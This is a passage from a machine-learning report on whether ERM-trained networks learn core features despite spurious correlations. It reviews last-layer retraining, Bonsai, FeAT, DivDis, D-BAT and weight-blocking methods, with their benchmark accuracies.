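A new last layer can make a network do well on changed data only if the network already has the core feature. Researchers can therefore test the claim that ERM learns only dominant features by replacing only the last layer of a network that relies on a spurious feature. Many networks then do well on the changed data, which is the strongest evidence that ERM often learns useful features without using them.

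### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, which has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary training data, including the spurious feature.
2. Freeze all layers except the last, and record the network's features for a second, much smaller dataset. Every group in this dataset is the same size, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
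3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new linear classifier to the recorded features.

Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. The largest has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56. The second dataset has only about 500 images, while the network has 2,048 features, so Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that lets the classifier ignore irrelevant features. They also average ten classifiers, each fitted to a different balanced sample.

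The table gives worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the network predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and in CivilComments, whether a comment is toxic.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | ERM, last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
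| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Group DRO trains the whole network to lower the loss on whichever group is doing worst, and it needs a group label for every training example. Refitting does about as well with group labels only for the small second dataset, but it somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary data. On Waterbirds, average accuracy with the groups in their training proportions fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when the groups are mixed that way.

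The 500 images could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. They also trained a network only on images in which the bird matched its background, so the background predicted every training label. This network scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the network trained on matching backgrounds could recognise birds almost as well.

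### Special training methods and pretraining

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that group DRO's advantage over ERM mostly disappears after refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six datasets, no special training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. If these methods had taught the network better core features, their advantage should have remained, so they had mostly learned a better last layer.

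The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The best network, a large ConvNeXt pretrained on an expanded version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images.

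Weight decay also affected the last layer and the features differently. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted, about five points below the best setting, but the highest worst-group accuracy afterwards. This fits Zhang and Bottou's finding that features transfer better when networks are trained without weight decay.

Refitting did not always give good results. On the satellite images, where the task is to classify each image as one of 62 types of building or land use, the best network still reached only 50.6% accuracy in its worst region. That could mean useful features were missing, or just that the task is hard.

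### Fitting the last layer to a new domain

In the benchmarks above, the training data usually contain a few examples from every group. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, studied a larger change, in which the test images come from a domain absent from training, such as a different style of image. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on several domains, froze its features and fitted a new last layer using examples from all domains, including the test domain. They call this "cheating" because the benchmark's usual rules forbid any use of the test domain. They tested the network on examples that were not used for fitting.

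Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a network trained in full on all the domains, although the gap was about five points in a few cases. Features from pretraining alone did not reliably do well with the same kind of last layer, so fine-tuning on the other domains had helped. The pattern also held when the network had fewer features, although the gain was smaller.

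Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the main difficulty is finding a last layer that works on new data. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the network trained on all the domains also came from a single ERM run, and both networks may lack features that further runs would find. The comparison between ERM and group DRO has the same limitation.

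### What the new data contribute

Last-layer retraining depends on having labelled data in which the spurious feature fails. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that refitting helps even when the refitting data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and refitting data, and kept the size of each dataset constant. Refitting tended to beat ERM only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data. On the four standard benchmarks in their usual proportions, without class balancing, refitting either made no clear difference or did harm.

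*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) proposes a version that needs no group labels. It weights each example in the refitting data in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class and γ is a tunable constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The paper argues that this balances the groups indirectly, since the original network does worst on minority examples.

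Their results show that refitting is limited without suitable data, but they support the claim about features. Refitting only the last layer on data with a given balance worked about as well as training the whole network on data with that balance. Balanced training therefore seems to add little to the features that unbalanced training provides, at least in pretrained networks like these.

Without data from the new distribution, the gains are much smaller. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proposed a method that never uses the test domain. It rescales the features of each training domain to a common mean and spread, then fits a single classifier constrained to favour no class on a domain's average image. It beat an ordinary last layer by about three points on the four domains of the Office-Home dataset. A feature can therefore be present but of little practical use, because the training data doesn't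 show which features will keep working.

A last layer can also fail because it no longer matches the features, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) show in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. On ten datasets, they compared fine-tuning a pretrained network with fitting only a new last layer, using in-distribution data for both. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy in-distribution (85% versus 83%) but lower average accuracy out-of-distribution (59% versus 66%).

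They explain this with a two-layer linear network. The gradient on its first layer is a combination of the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that those inputs cover, and inputs in other directions keep their old features. The last layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Fitting the last layer first and fine-tuning afterwards reduces this problem, and it scored 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data. Refitting the last layer on new data might also correct the mismatch, and the result would look the same as if refitting had given more weight to a neglected feature.

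### Which features did ERM learn?

Much of the evidence from Waterbirds concerns features that the network had before it saw the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. The large ConvNeXt reached 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. The ConvNeXt's pretraining data include many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

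Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights. On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, far below the pretrained network's 92.9%. Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training images, which may be too few for a network to learn the missing features, so this result doesn't show that ERM failed to learn features it could have learned.

CelebA gives better evidence for the claim about ERM. When the network was trained from random starting weights, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, close to the 88.3% reached with pretraining. ImageNet features with no training on CelebA reached only 73.1%, so the network learns useful features for hair colour from training on CelebA.

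However, the training task required those features. About 44% of the images show women who are not blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who are not blond and 1% blond men. Most people of either gender are not blond, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond", which is correct for 85% of the images. The network's average accuracy was above 95%, which it could not have reached without features for hair. CelebA therefore shows that a last layer can misuse a core feature, but it doesn't test whether ERM learns features that the training task doesn't require.

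By contrast, *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) finds in a theoretical analysis that a two-layer convolutional network quickly learns the spurious feature, while its response to the core feature barely changes from its initial value. The result is compatible with the Waterbirds results, because a pretrained network starts with good features for birds and would keep them even if training hardly changed them. It is harder to reconcile with CelebA, where a network that started from random weights learned a good deal about hair. The difference may be that gender predicts hair colour too poorly for the network to do the training task using gender alone.

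### What a successful probe can show

Last-layer retraining is a linear probe whose labels come from the original task, so it has the same weaknesses as other probes. One is that it can succeed at distinctions the network's training gave it no reason to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with MNIST-CIFAR and two similar datasets that replace the photographs with other digits or items of clothing. They trained a network on the top digit alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom half. Its accuracy was 92.5% at telling sevens from nines, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks, where guessing would give 50%.

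They compared this control with networks trained on the full stacked images. When the top digit predicted 95% or 99% of the labels, the probe did better on these networks than on the control for all three kinds of picture, so training had taught them something about the bottom half. When the top digit predicted every label, the probe still did better than on the control for sevens and nines, scoring about 99%, but not for clothing or vehicles. Without the control, a score above 90% for clothing would look like strong evidence of a learned feature.

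A probe can sometimes detect a feature that hardly varies, and Kirichenko and colleagues make this easier by rescaling every feature to the same spread before refitting. Rescaling is reasonable for testing what a linear classifier can recover, but the result is weak evidence of how easily other methods, such as fine-tuning on a few examples, could use the feature.

A spurious feature can still influence a network that reaches high accuracy after its last layer is refitted. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in their own tests on ImageNet photographs. On images that combine an object with a random background, a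 network with the original features and an ordinary last layer predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time. Refitting the last layer on such images lowered this only to 11.2%. Some individual features may respond to both object and background, in which case a linear classifier could not fully separate the two.

Refitting the last layer falls much further short when the task is to make a network rely on shape instead of texture. Kirichenko and colleagues used images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another, and measured how often a network followed the shape. An ordinary ImageNet network followed it 21.4% of the time. Training a whole network on images with altered textures raised the rate to 81.4%, while refitting only the last layer on those images raised it to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain. The ordinary network probably lacks some of the shape features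 that full training produces, or has them in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate from texture.

### Enough for one task

These results are compatible with those from repeated runs, because the two kinds of experiment test the features on different tasks. In the repeated-run experiments, joining ten ImageNet networks raised accuracy on iNaturalist18 by almost 12 points, and Yunis found a similar advantage on other data. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has good enough features to separate landbirds from waterbirds, but not to tell apart the thousands of species in iNaturalist18.

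Last-layer retraining estimates C\*(Φ), as defined at the start of the report, for one set of labels on one new distribution. A low value shows that the features Φ are good enough for that task, but C\*(Φ) could still be high for other tasks, and adding the features of another run could still change it. A rich representation would have to do well on many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind when choosing the benchmark.

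The benchmarks with a known spurious feature also make it fairly likely that ERM will learn the core features. The labels describe these features, such as the type of a bird or the colour of someone's hair, so learning them helps the network predict the labels unless the spurious feature already does so almost perfectly. Transfer to a new task may need features that didn't help predict the original labels. Finding that ERM learns the core features is therefore weak evidence that it learns these other features.

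### Telling missing features from unused ones

We can separate the two causes of failure by comparing the accuracy of three networks on the new data: the original network, the same network with its last layer refitted, and a reference network trained without the spurious correlation. The gain from refitting measures how much accuracy the original network lost by using its features badly. The remaining gap to the reference network estimates how much it lost because features were missing or poorly formed.

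Kirichenko and colleagues report all three for a version of ColoredMNIST with five classes. Each class contains two digits and is tied to one colour. The reference network, trained on data with no link between colour and class, had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| How often colour matches the class in training | Original last layer | Refitted last layer | Gain from refitting | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
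| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 50.8 | 2.9 |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 80.4 | 14.1 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 77.3 | 17.2 |

When colour predicts the label imperfectly, nearly all the lost accuracy comes from the last layer. The remaining gap grows once colour predicts almost every label, as theories of gradient starvation would suggest. Even then most of the lost accuracy is recoverable, but much of the 77.3% in the last row may come from the random features the network started with. Song and colleagues' probe could identify most digits even from an untrained network, though the networks and tests differ.

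Four further measurements would help to settle such cases:

- **Refit the starting network.** This is the usual comparison with an untrained network. For a pretrained network, it shows what pretraining had already provided.
- **Vary the amount of refitting data.** If accuracy keeps rising as the refitting set grows, the feature may be present but too faint to find with a few hundred examples. The penalty on weights matters here too. Without it, Kirichenko and colleagues' result on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.
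- **Probe the earlier layers.** A network may compute a feature and then lose it before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) refits on features selected from all layers, and finds that most of the useful ones come from the deeper layers.
- **Add the features of another run.** If this improves the refitted classifier while the total number of features stays the same, the second run supplies something that the first lacks or represents poorly.

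The last measurement would combine repeated runs with last-layer retraining on a task with a known core feature. Izmailov and colleagues left open a closely related test of whether ensembles, Rich Feature Construction and other methods for increasing feature diversity can produce better features than ERM when all of them get a refitted last layer.

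## Trials of methods that train in several rounds

Separate training runs differ only by chance, so they can all learn the same dominant feature and miss the same others, as Shah and colleagues' ensembles did. Several methods try to avoid this by training a network, identifying what its features miss, and training again in a way that favors other features. They then merge the results or choose among them. The methods differ mainly in how they detect what is missing.

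### Why a rich starting point might help

Zhang and colleagues developed Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai, because of a problem with existing methods for out-of-distribution robustness. Many of these methods use several training sets in which the spurious feature varies in reliability, and they penalise a network for relying on features that vary in this way. One of them, IRMv1, adds a penalty if scaling the network's outputs up or down would lower its loss on any single set. In ColoredMNIST, colour is more reliable in one training set than in the other, so a network that relies on colour should be more confident on the first set, and no single scale suits both. A single scale is enough for a network that relies on shape, because shape is equally reliable in both sets.

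These penalties are hard to optimise, so the nine methods failed when training started from random weights. The usual remedy is to train with ERM first and add the penalty later. The results then depended heavily on the length of the ERM stage, and making it too long could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

The penalties are also too weak to stop a network from relying on colour. Zhang and colleagues started six of the methods from a network that relied on shape alone, having been trained on digits without the colour cue. Even at the largest penalty, further training made the network rely more on colour, and test accuracy fell. They note that wrong solutions may also satisfy some of the penalties, a problem that stronger enforcement would not fix.

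Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, each input contains a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. The core feature disagrees with the label with probability α in every training set, and the spurious feature disagrees with probability β, which varies between sets. They prove that ERM in a two-layer convolutional network learns both features at the same time. If the spurious feature agrees with the label more often on average than the core feature does, its weight grows faster at every step.

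ColoredMNIST has α = 0.25 and an average β of 0.15. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence, so each feature grows in proportion to its correlation with the label, which is 1 − 2α = 0.5 for shape and 1 − 2β = 0.7 for colour. The network learns shape too, but more slowly, which would explain why ERM can fail on new data and still do well once someone refits the last layer. The theorem assumes a linear activation function. It also doesn't cover a redundant feature such as b in the earlier example, because neither of its features is perfect and each adds something the other lacks.

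Chen and colleagues also prove that a strong IRMv1 penalty, applied from the start, stops the network from learning either feature. After enough ERM training, a step of IRMv1 strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if the network has barely learned the core feature during ERM, the same step weakens it further. In this model, the penalty only strengthens or weakens features the network already has and doesn't create new ones, so starting with a richer set of features should help.

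### How Bonsai works

Suppose a network has features Φ, and the training data are divided into groups. Let Cᵢ(Φ, w) be the average loss on group i when the last layer has weights w. Bonsai's theory starts from the mix of groups on which the features do worst, even with the best possible last layer:

R = the maximum, over all mixes λ, of the minimum, over all w, of Σ λᵢ Cᵢ(Φ, w).

The next step is to train new features on this worst mix. If they bring the loss below R, they contain information that the old features lack.

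Done literally, this would mean merging old and new features after every round. Zhang and colleagues avoid that with a standard theorem. Because the loss is convex in w, R also equals the lowest value that any last layer on Φ can achieve for its largest group loss. A new network that gets its largest group loss below R must therefore have found something new, and merging can wait until the end. The practical algorithm has three stages:

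1. Train a network with ERM, and split the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from random weights, always lowering the loss on whichever group is currently worst. Stop when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Split the examples again by whether this network gets them right, add the two new groups to the old ones, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
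3. Merge the networks by distillation. One new network has a separate linear output layer for each round, and learns to reproduce the answers of that round's network.

The output layers have to be simple. If each were a whole network, the shared part could pass on the raw pixels and still allow perfect imitation.

On ColoredMNIST, the first network relies on colour and classifies about 85% of the training examples correctly. Colour agrees with the label in all the examples the network gets right and disagrees in all those it gets wrong, so any use of colour that lowers the loss on one group raises the loss on the other. Shape is right 75% of the time in both groups, so the second network learns shape.

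If the first network makes no mistakes, there is no second group and Bonsai stops. Zhang and colleagues consider this harmless, because features that predict every label in all the training sets are already reliable across those sets. But it means Bonsai can't help with MNIST-CIFAR, where the digits alone predict every label, or with any redundant feature like b.

After two rounds of Bonsai on ColoredMNIST, Zhang and colleagues froze the merged features and applied six robustness methods to them. Test accuracy was between 68.4% and 70.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without the colour cue. When the same methods started from ERM, accuracy ranged from 50.7% to 69.3%. The best of them therefore gained little from Bonsai, although the ERM starts were helped by choosing their training length by test accuracy. An ordinary last layer on the frozen Bonsai features reached only 35.6%,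 because ordinary training does not favour shape over colour even when the representation contains shape.

Merging was also safer than keeping only the second network's feature. One published method, which looks for the second-easiest feature and relies on that alone, scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST. When Zhang and colleagues changed the noise so that shape predicted the label better than colour did, its score fell to 51.0%. On this version, the six robustness methods scored between 71.9% and 84.0% with frozen Bonsai features.

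### Tumour images from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. A network must tell whether the centre of a tissue image contains a tumour, and the images come from five hospitals whose equipment and procedures may differ. Training uses about 302,000 images from three hospitals, and testing uses about 85,000 from another. Zhang and Bottou compared several starting representations, each followed by ERM training, and tuned all settings on data from the training hospitals.

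| Starting representation | Test accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One ERM run | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| Two runs joined (CAT) | 74.3% | 8.0 |
| Twenty runs joined (CAT) | 76.5% | 0.5 |
| One network distilled from two runs | 66.9% | 4.8 |
| One network distilled from twenty runs | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Bonsai with two rounds | 78.2% | 2.6 |

Bonsai scores 11 points higher than the network distilled from two ordinary runs. Both methods train two networks and distil them into one of the usual size, so the difference probably comes from Bonsai's reweighting of the data. Against twenty joined runs, Bonsai's lead is smaller than its own standard deviation, but Bonsai needs far fewer runs.

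The merged features, kept frozen, scored 78.2%, compared with 66.6% for the first network and 73.2% for the second, so the gain must come from using features of both. When Zhang and colleagues continued training the merged features with ERM, accuracy fell to 72.8%, much as fine-tuning had removed most of the benefit of joined networks. Adding robustness penalties while keeping the features frozen did not improve accuracy, which was 77.8% to 78.0%.

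Zhang and colleagues also applied robustness methods to frozen ERM features and reached only 69.6%. They took this as evidence against Rosenfeld and colleagues' view that ERM may already learn good enough features. But all of these last layers were trained on data from the training hospitals, so their failure at a new hospital can't show whether the features were missing or the last layer weighted them wrongly.

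### Adding features without starting again

Chen and colleagues tested this directly while evaluating their own method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT). FeAT also splits the examples into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. Unlike Bonsai, it keeps training the same network and only replaces the last layer in each round. In round k it minimises

(largest loss on any "wrong" group, using the new last layer) + λ · (total loss on the "right" groups, using their old last layers).

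The first term pushes the network to learn new features, and the second preserves features used by the last layers from earlier rounds. The final classifier averages the last layers from all rounds. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues used a lighter version that keeps only the groups and last layer from the previous round.

They compared ERM, Bonsai and FeAT on several datasets with roughly equal numbers of training steps. They then refitted the last layer on data in which the spurious correlation does not hold. Camelyon17 has no suitable data for this, so they used a random mixture of its training and test images. The table gives average accuracy for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets.

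| Dataset | Last layer | ERM | Bonsai | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Ordinary | 74.3% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| Camelyon17 | Refitted | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 55.5% | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| CivilComments | Refitted | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Satellite images | Ordinary | 33.6% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| Satellite images | Refitted | 42.0% | 43.3% | 43.5% |

With an ordinary last layer, FeAT led ERM by 12.6 points on CivilComments and 3.5 on Camelyon17. Refitting the last layer removed both leads. On two other datasets, refitting lowered the scores of all three methods, and FeAT led ERM by at most 1.3 points.

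This answers much of the question that Izmailov and colleagues left open, at least for Bonsai and FeAT. On these tasks, ERM learned features about as useful as those from methods designed to find more. The extra rounds seem mainly to have made the core features more prominent, so an ordinary last layer gave them more weight. This helps when there is no suitable data for refitting the last layer. However, the comparison uses the original labels, so it does not test whether extra rounds add features that are useful for new tasks.

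Bonsai's advantage over ERM on Camelyon17 also disappears in this comparison. ERM scored 74.3% here and 66.6% in the earlier work, so longer training may account for part of the original gap. But Bonsai has to divide a fixed number of steps among its rounds and the final merging, which may leave each network undertrained.

### Making networks disagree

Other methods look for several classifiers that fit the training data equally well but respond differently to other inputs. These methods don't need the first network to make mistakes.

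Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) do this using only the training data in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. They train many classifiers in parallel and compare their gradients, which measure how much each classifier's top score would change if each input value changed slightly. A penalty on the dot product of two classifiers' gradients pushes them to be sensitive to different parts of the input. All the classifiers still have to give the right answers on the training examples, but because their gradients differ, their answers diverge on inputs farther from those examples.

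Their main test extends MNIST-CIFAR to four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Any one block is enough to predict every training label. For each block, they tested how well the best classifier in the collection did when only that block carried information about the label.

| Block | 32 ordinary networks | 96 networks with the penalty | Network trained on that block alone |
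|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

The ordinary networks all relied on the digit, while the penalised collection contained classifiers for all four blocks. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to remedy gradient starvation, did no better here than ordinary training.

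The gains on natural images were small. For photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 classifiers improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, and spectral decoupling did almost as well at 67.0%. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best classifier improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average. Achieving these figures requires picking the best classifier, which takes information about the new data.

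The activity classifiers also shared a frozen, pretrained network. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, point out that this restricts the method to features the shared network has kept. Their own method, D-BAT, trains a complete second network. It must fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples from outside the training distribution. With two classes, if the networks give the first class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty on each unlabelled example is

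−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

If both networks give a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.20.

They justify this with a worst-case argument. If some function fits both the training data and the new data, then the first network's error on the new data is at most its largest disagreement there with any function that fits the training data. Training the second network to disagree with the first as much as possible estimates this limit and also produces an alternative that might be right.

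However, two classifiers can disagree completely while relying on the same features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) notes that this happens when one classifier reverses every answer of the other on the new data. Its method, DivDis, instead makes their predictions statistically independent, so that knowing one classifier's answer on an unlabelled example does not help predict the other's. The classifiers are separate output layers on one shared network, which is trained at the same time. A few labels then determine which output layer to use. Most experiments used two output layers and 16 labels, for the examples on which the two layers differed most.

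Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird matches its background. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinary networks and 36.0% for the better of two, chosen using labels. On MNIST-CIFAR it exceeded 75%, while ordinary training and two robustness methods did no better than guessing. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new data than last-layer retraining did with 128. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that a network trained on birds with matching backgrounds already recognised birds well, so on Waterbirds DivDis may mostly bring existing features into use. This explanation is less certain for the MNIST-CIFAR result.

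DivDis scored 90.4% on Camelyon17, compared with 78.2% for Bonsai, but it used about 600,000 unlabelled images from a hospital outside the training set, while Bonsai used none. Other methods with access to unlabelled images scored between 67.7% and 86.7%.

### How much the unlabelled data matter

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested D-BAT and DivDis independently. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the true label in the unlabelled data. On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT did best when the feature and label never agreed, and DivDis did best when they agreed half the time. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy away from its best setting.

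The difference comes from the loss functions. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example. A classifier that always disagrees with the spurious feature is right on all of these examples if the feature is always wrong on them, but on only half if the feature is right half the time. DivDis rewards independence, and the true label is independent of the spurious feature only when that feature is right half the time. When the spurious feature is right on every unlabelled example, neither method can separate it from the core feature.

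A developer therefore needs unlabelled data in which the features predict different labels, and some idea of how often they do. The choice of network matters too. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, using the second-best architecture or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. With the training data fixed, Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made a fully connected network generalise while a ResNet18 did no better than guessing, and other data that reversed the result. The second classifier still finds whichever alternative its network learns most easily, which may be another spurious feature. Training more than two classifiers didn't meaningfully help, even though Benoit and colleagues assumed the best one would always be chosen.

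### Blocking directions in the weights

Yunis wanted a method that needs neither mistakes nor data from the new distribution. The method uses singular value decomposition to split each of a network's weight matrices into directions, each of which pairs a pattern in the layer's input with a pattern in its output. In several kinds of network, Yunis removed the weaker half of the directions from every matrix except the last layer's, and performance hardly changed. The strongest directions therefore seem to contain most of what a network has learned.

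The method trains a network until it converges and records the three strongest input directions in each layer. It then resets the weights and trains again, removing any part of the weights or their updates that lies along a recorded direction. If the columns of V are the recorded directions, each update ∇W becomes

∇W(I − VVᵀ).

Each round adds three more directions to the list.

Yunis applied this to a small fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, and tested each round by replacing either the digit or the photograph with one from the other class while keeping the label. In the first rounds, replacing the digit made nearly every answer wrong, and replacing the photograph changed almost nothing. In later rounds, replacing the digit caused errors on fewer than half the images, and replacing the photograph on more than 60%. The network had begun to rely on the photograph, although training used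 no information about which half mattered.

In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer's weights were digit detectors. Over the next rounds, the directions picked out finer and finer curves in the digit, and the photograph became important only after that. The method came to rely on the photograph by using up much of the information in the digit, and error on ordinary test images rose as it did so.

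Two comparisons suggest that the matrix structure is essential. When Yunis flattened each matrix into one long vector before blocking, the networks kept ignoring the photographs, probably because a vector with so many entries can avoid a few directions without changing much. Networks trained with Muon, an optimiser that gives more weight to weak directions, also ignored the photographs. The probes of the middle layers give weaker support. Their accuracy on the photographs rose only from 65.1% in early rounds to 69.3% in late ones, and the late figure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

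### Different weights can compute the same feature

The method hardly helped on larger networks. In Yunis's test of transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, joined networks with blocked directions reached 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random seed. The blocked networks all started from the same random weights, so blocking produced about as much useful variety as changing the seed.

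A feature is a function of the input, and blocking constrains only the weights. Two weight vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, but they can still compute nearly the same feature, for several reasons:

- **Inputs can be correlated.** If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, a unit that reads only the first and a unit that reads only the second have orthogonal weights and identical outputs.
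- **Small weights can cancel a large overlap.** Suppose one vector has a weight of 1 on an important input and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others, and a second vector has 1 and −0.01. Their dot product is 1 − 10,000 × 0.0001 = 0. On examples where only the important input is active, they respond identically.
- **Hidden units can trade places.** If the first network computes a digit detector in unit 1, its next layer has a strong direction that reads unit 1. A second network that cannot use that direction can compute the same detector in unit 2 and read it from there.

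Yunis suspects the last two. The middle layers of the blocked networks were about as similar to each other as those of networks with different seeds, by a measure that ignores the order of the units.

### Penalising similar representations

Yunis then used that measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), as a penalty. For a batch of images, one records how similar each pair of images looks to a network, as the dot product of their feature vectors after subtracting the average. This gives a table K₁ for one network and K₂ for another. CKA is their normalised overlap:

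CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. It equals 1 if the two networks see the same pattern of similarities between images. Swapping hidden units leaves the tables unchanged, so a network can't lower its CKA that way.

Each new network minimises its ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to its CKA with an earlier network, averaged over several middle layers. The earlier network is picked at random for each batch. This penalty raised the joined networks to 35.7% on CIFAR-100, almost six points above joined networks trained from different random seeds.

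This is the strongest evidence here that added pressure finds features for a new task. The networks never saw CIFAR-100 during training, and both groups were tested with the same kind of probe. Yunis reports the best result over several choices of layers and penalty strengths, which may inflate the gain a little, but the standard deviations are only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Yunis tested only one small architecture and one pair of datasets for this result, and the same penalty gave no gain over random seeds in Yunis's language-model trials.

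### Costs and the risk of useless novelty

All these methods take more computation than one ordinary training run. Two-round Bonsai trains two networks and then a third to merge them, and Chen and colleagues calculate that each step also takes more computation as groups accumulate. DivDis avoids separate runs but roughly doubles the computation in each training step. Yunis's penalty compares each new network with only one earlier network at a time, because using all of them would take too much memory or storage. The trained networks then have to stay side by side, which makes the final model several times larger. Distillation would shrink it, but on Camelyon17 distilling twenty joined networks into one lowered the score by about three points.

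Pressure to find something new can also produce useless or harmful features. On ColoredMNIST, label noise makes about 4% of the training labels contradict both colour and shape. Once a method has found both features, a network trained to fit these examples can do little except memorise them. Yunis raises a related objection that, in methods that focus on mistakes, the shrinking set of mistakes can contain spurious patterns of its own. Bonsai reduces this risk by keeping the correctly classified examples as separate groups, but a small group of mistakes can still dominate training whenever its loss is the largest.

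On Camelyon17, the network from Bonsai's third round scored only 61.8%, and including its features lowered the merged result from 78.2% to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the weaker features and the difficulty of fitting more features into a network of the same size.

An extra round hurt FeAT even more on ColoredMNIST. Test accuracy was 11.1% after the first round, 70.6% after the second and 10.1% after the third. Training accuracy in the third round was 84.9%, almost the same as in the first, so the network had probably gone back to using colour. The lighter version of FeAT keeps only the examples misclassified in the latest round. After the second round, these are the examples where shape predicts the wrong label, and colour predicts the right label for most of them.

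Chen and colleagues can detect this failure without data from the new distribution. They measure the old last layer's accuracy on the examples it used to get right, and this accuracy fell from 88% to 44% in the third round. The check shows that the network has lost a feature, but not whether its replacement is core or spurious.

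## Trials of changes within a single training run

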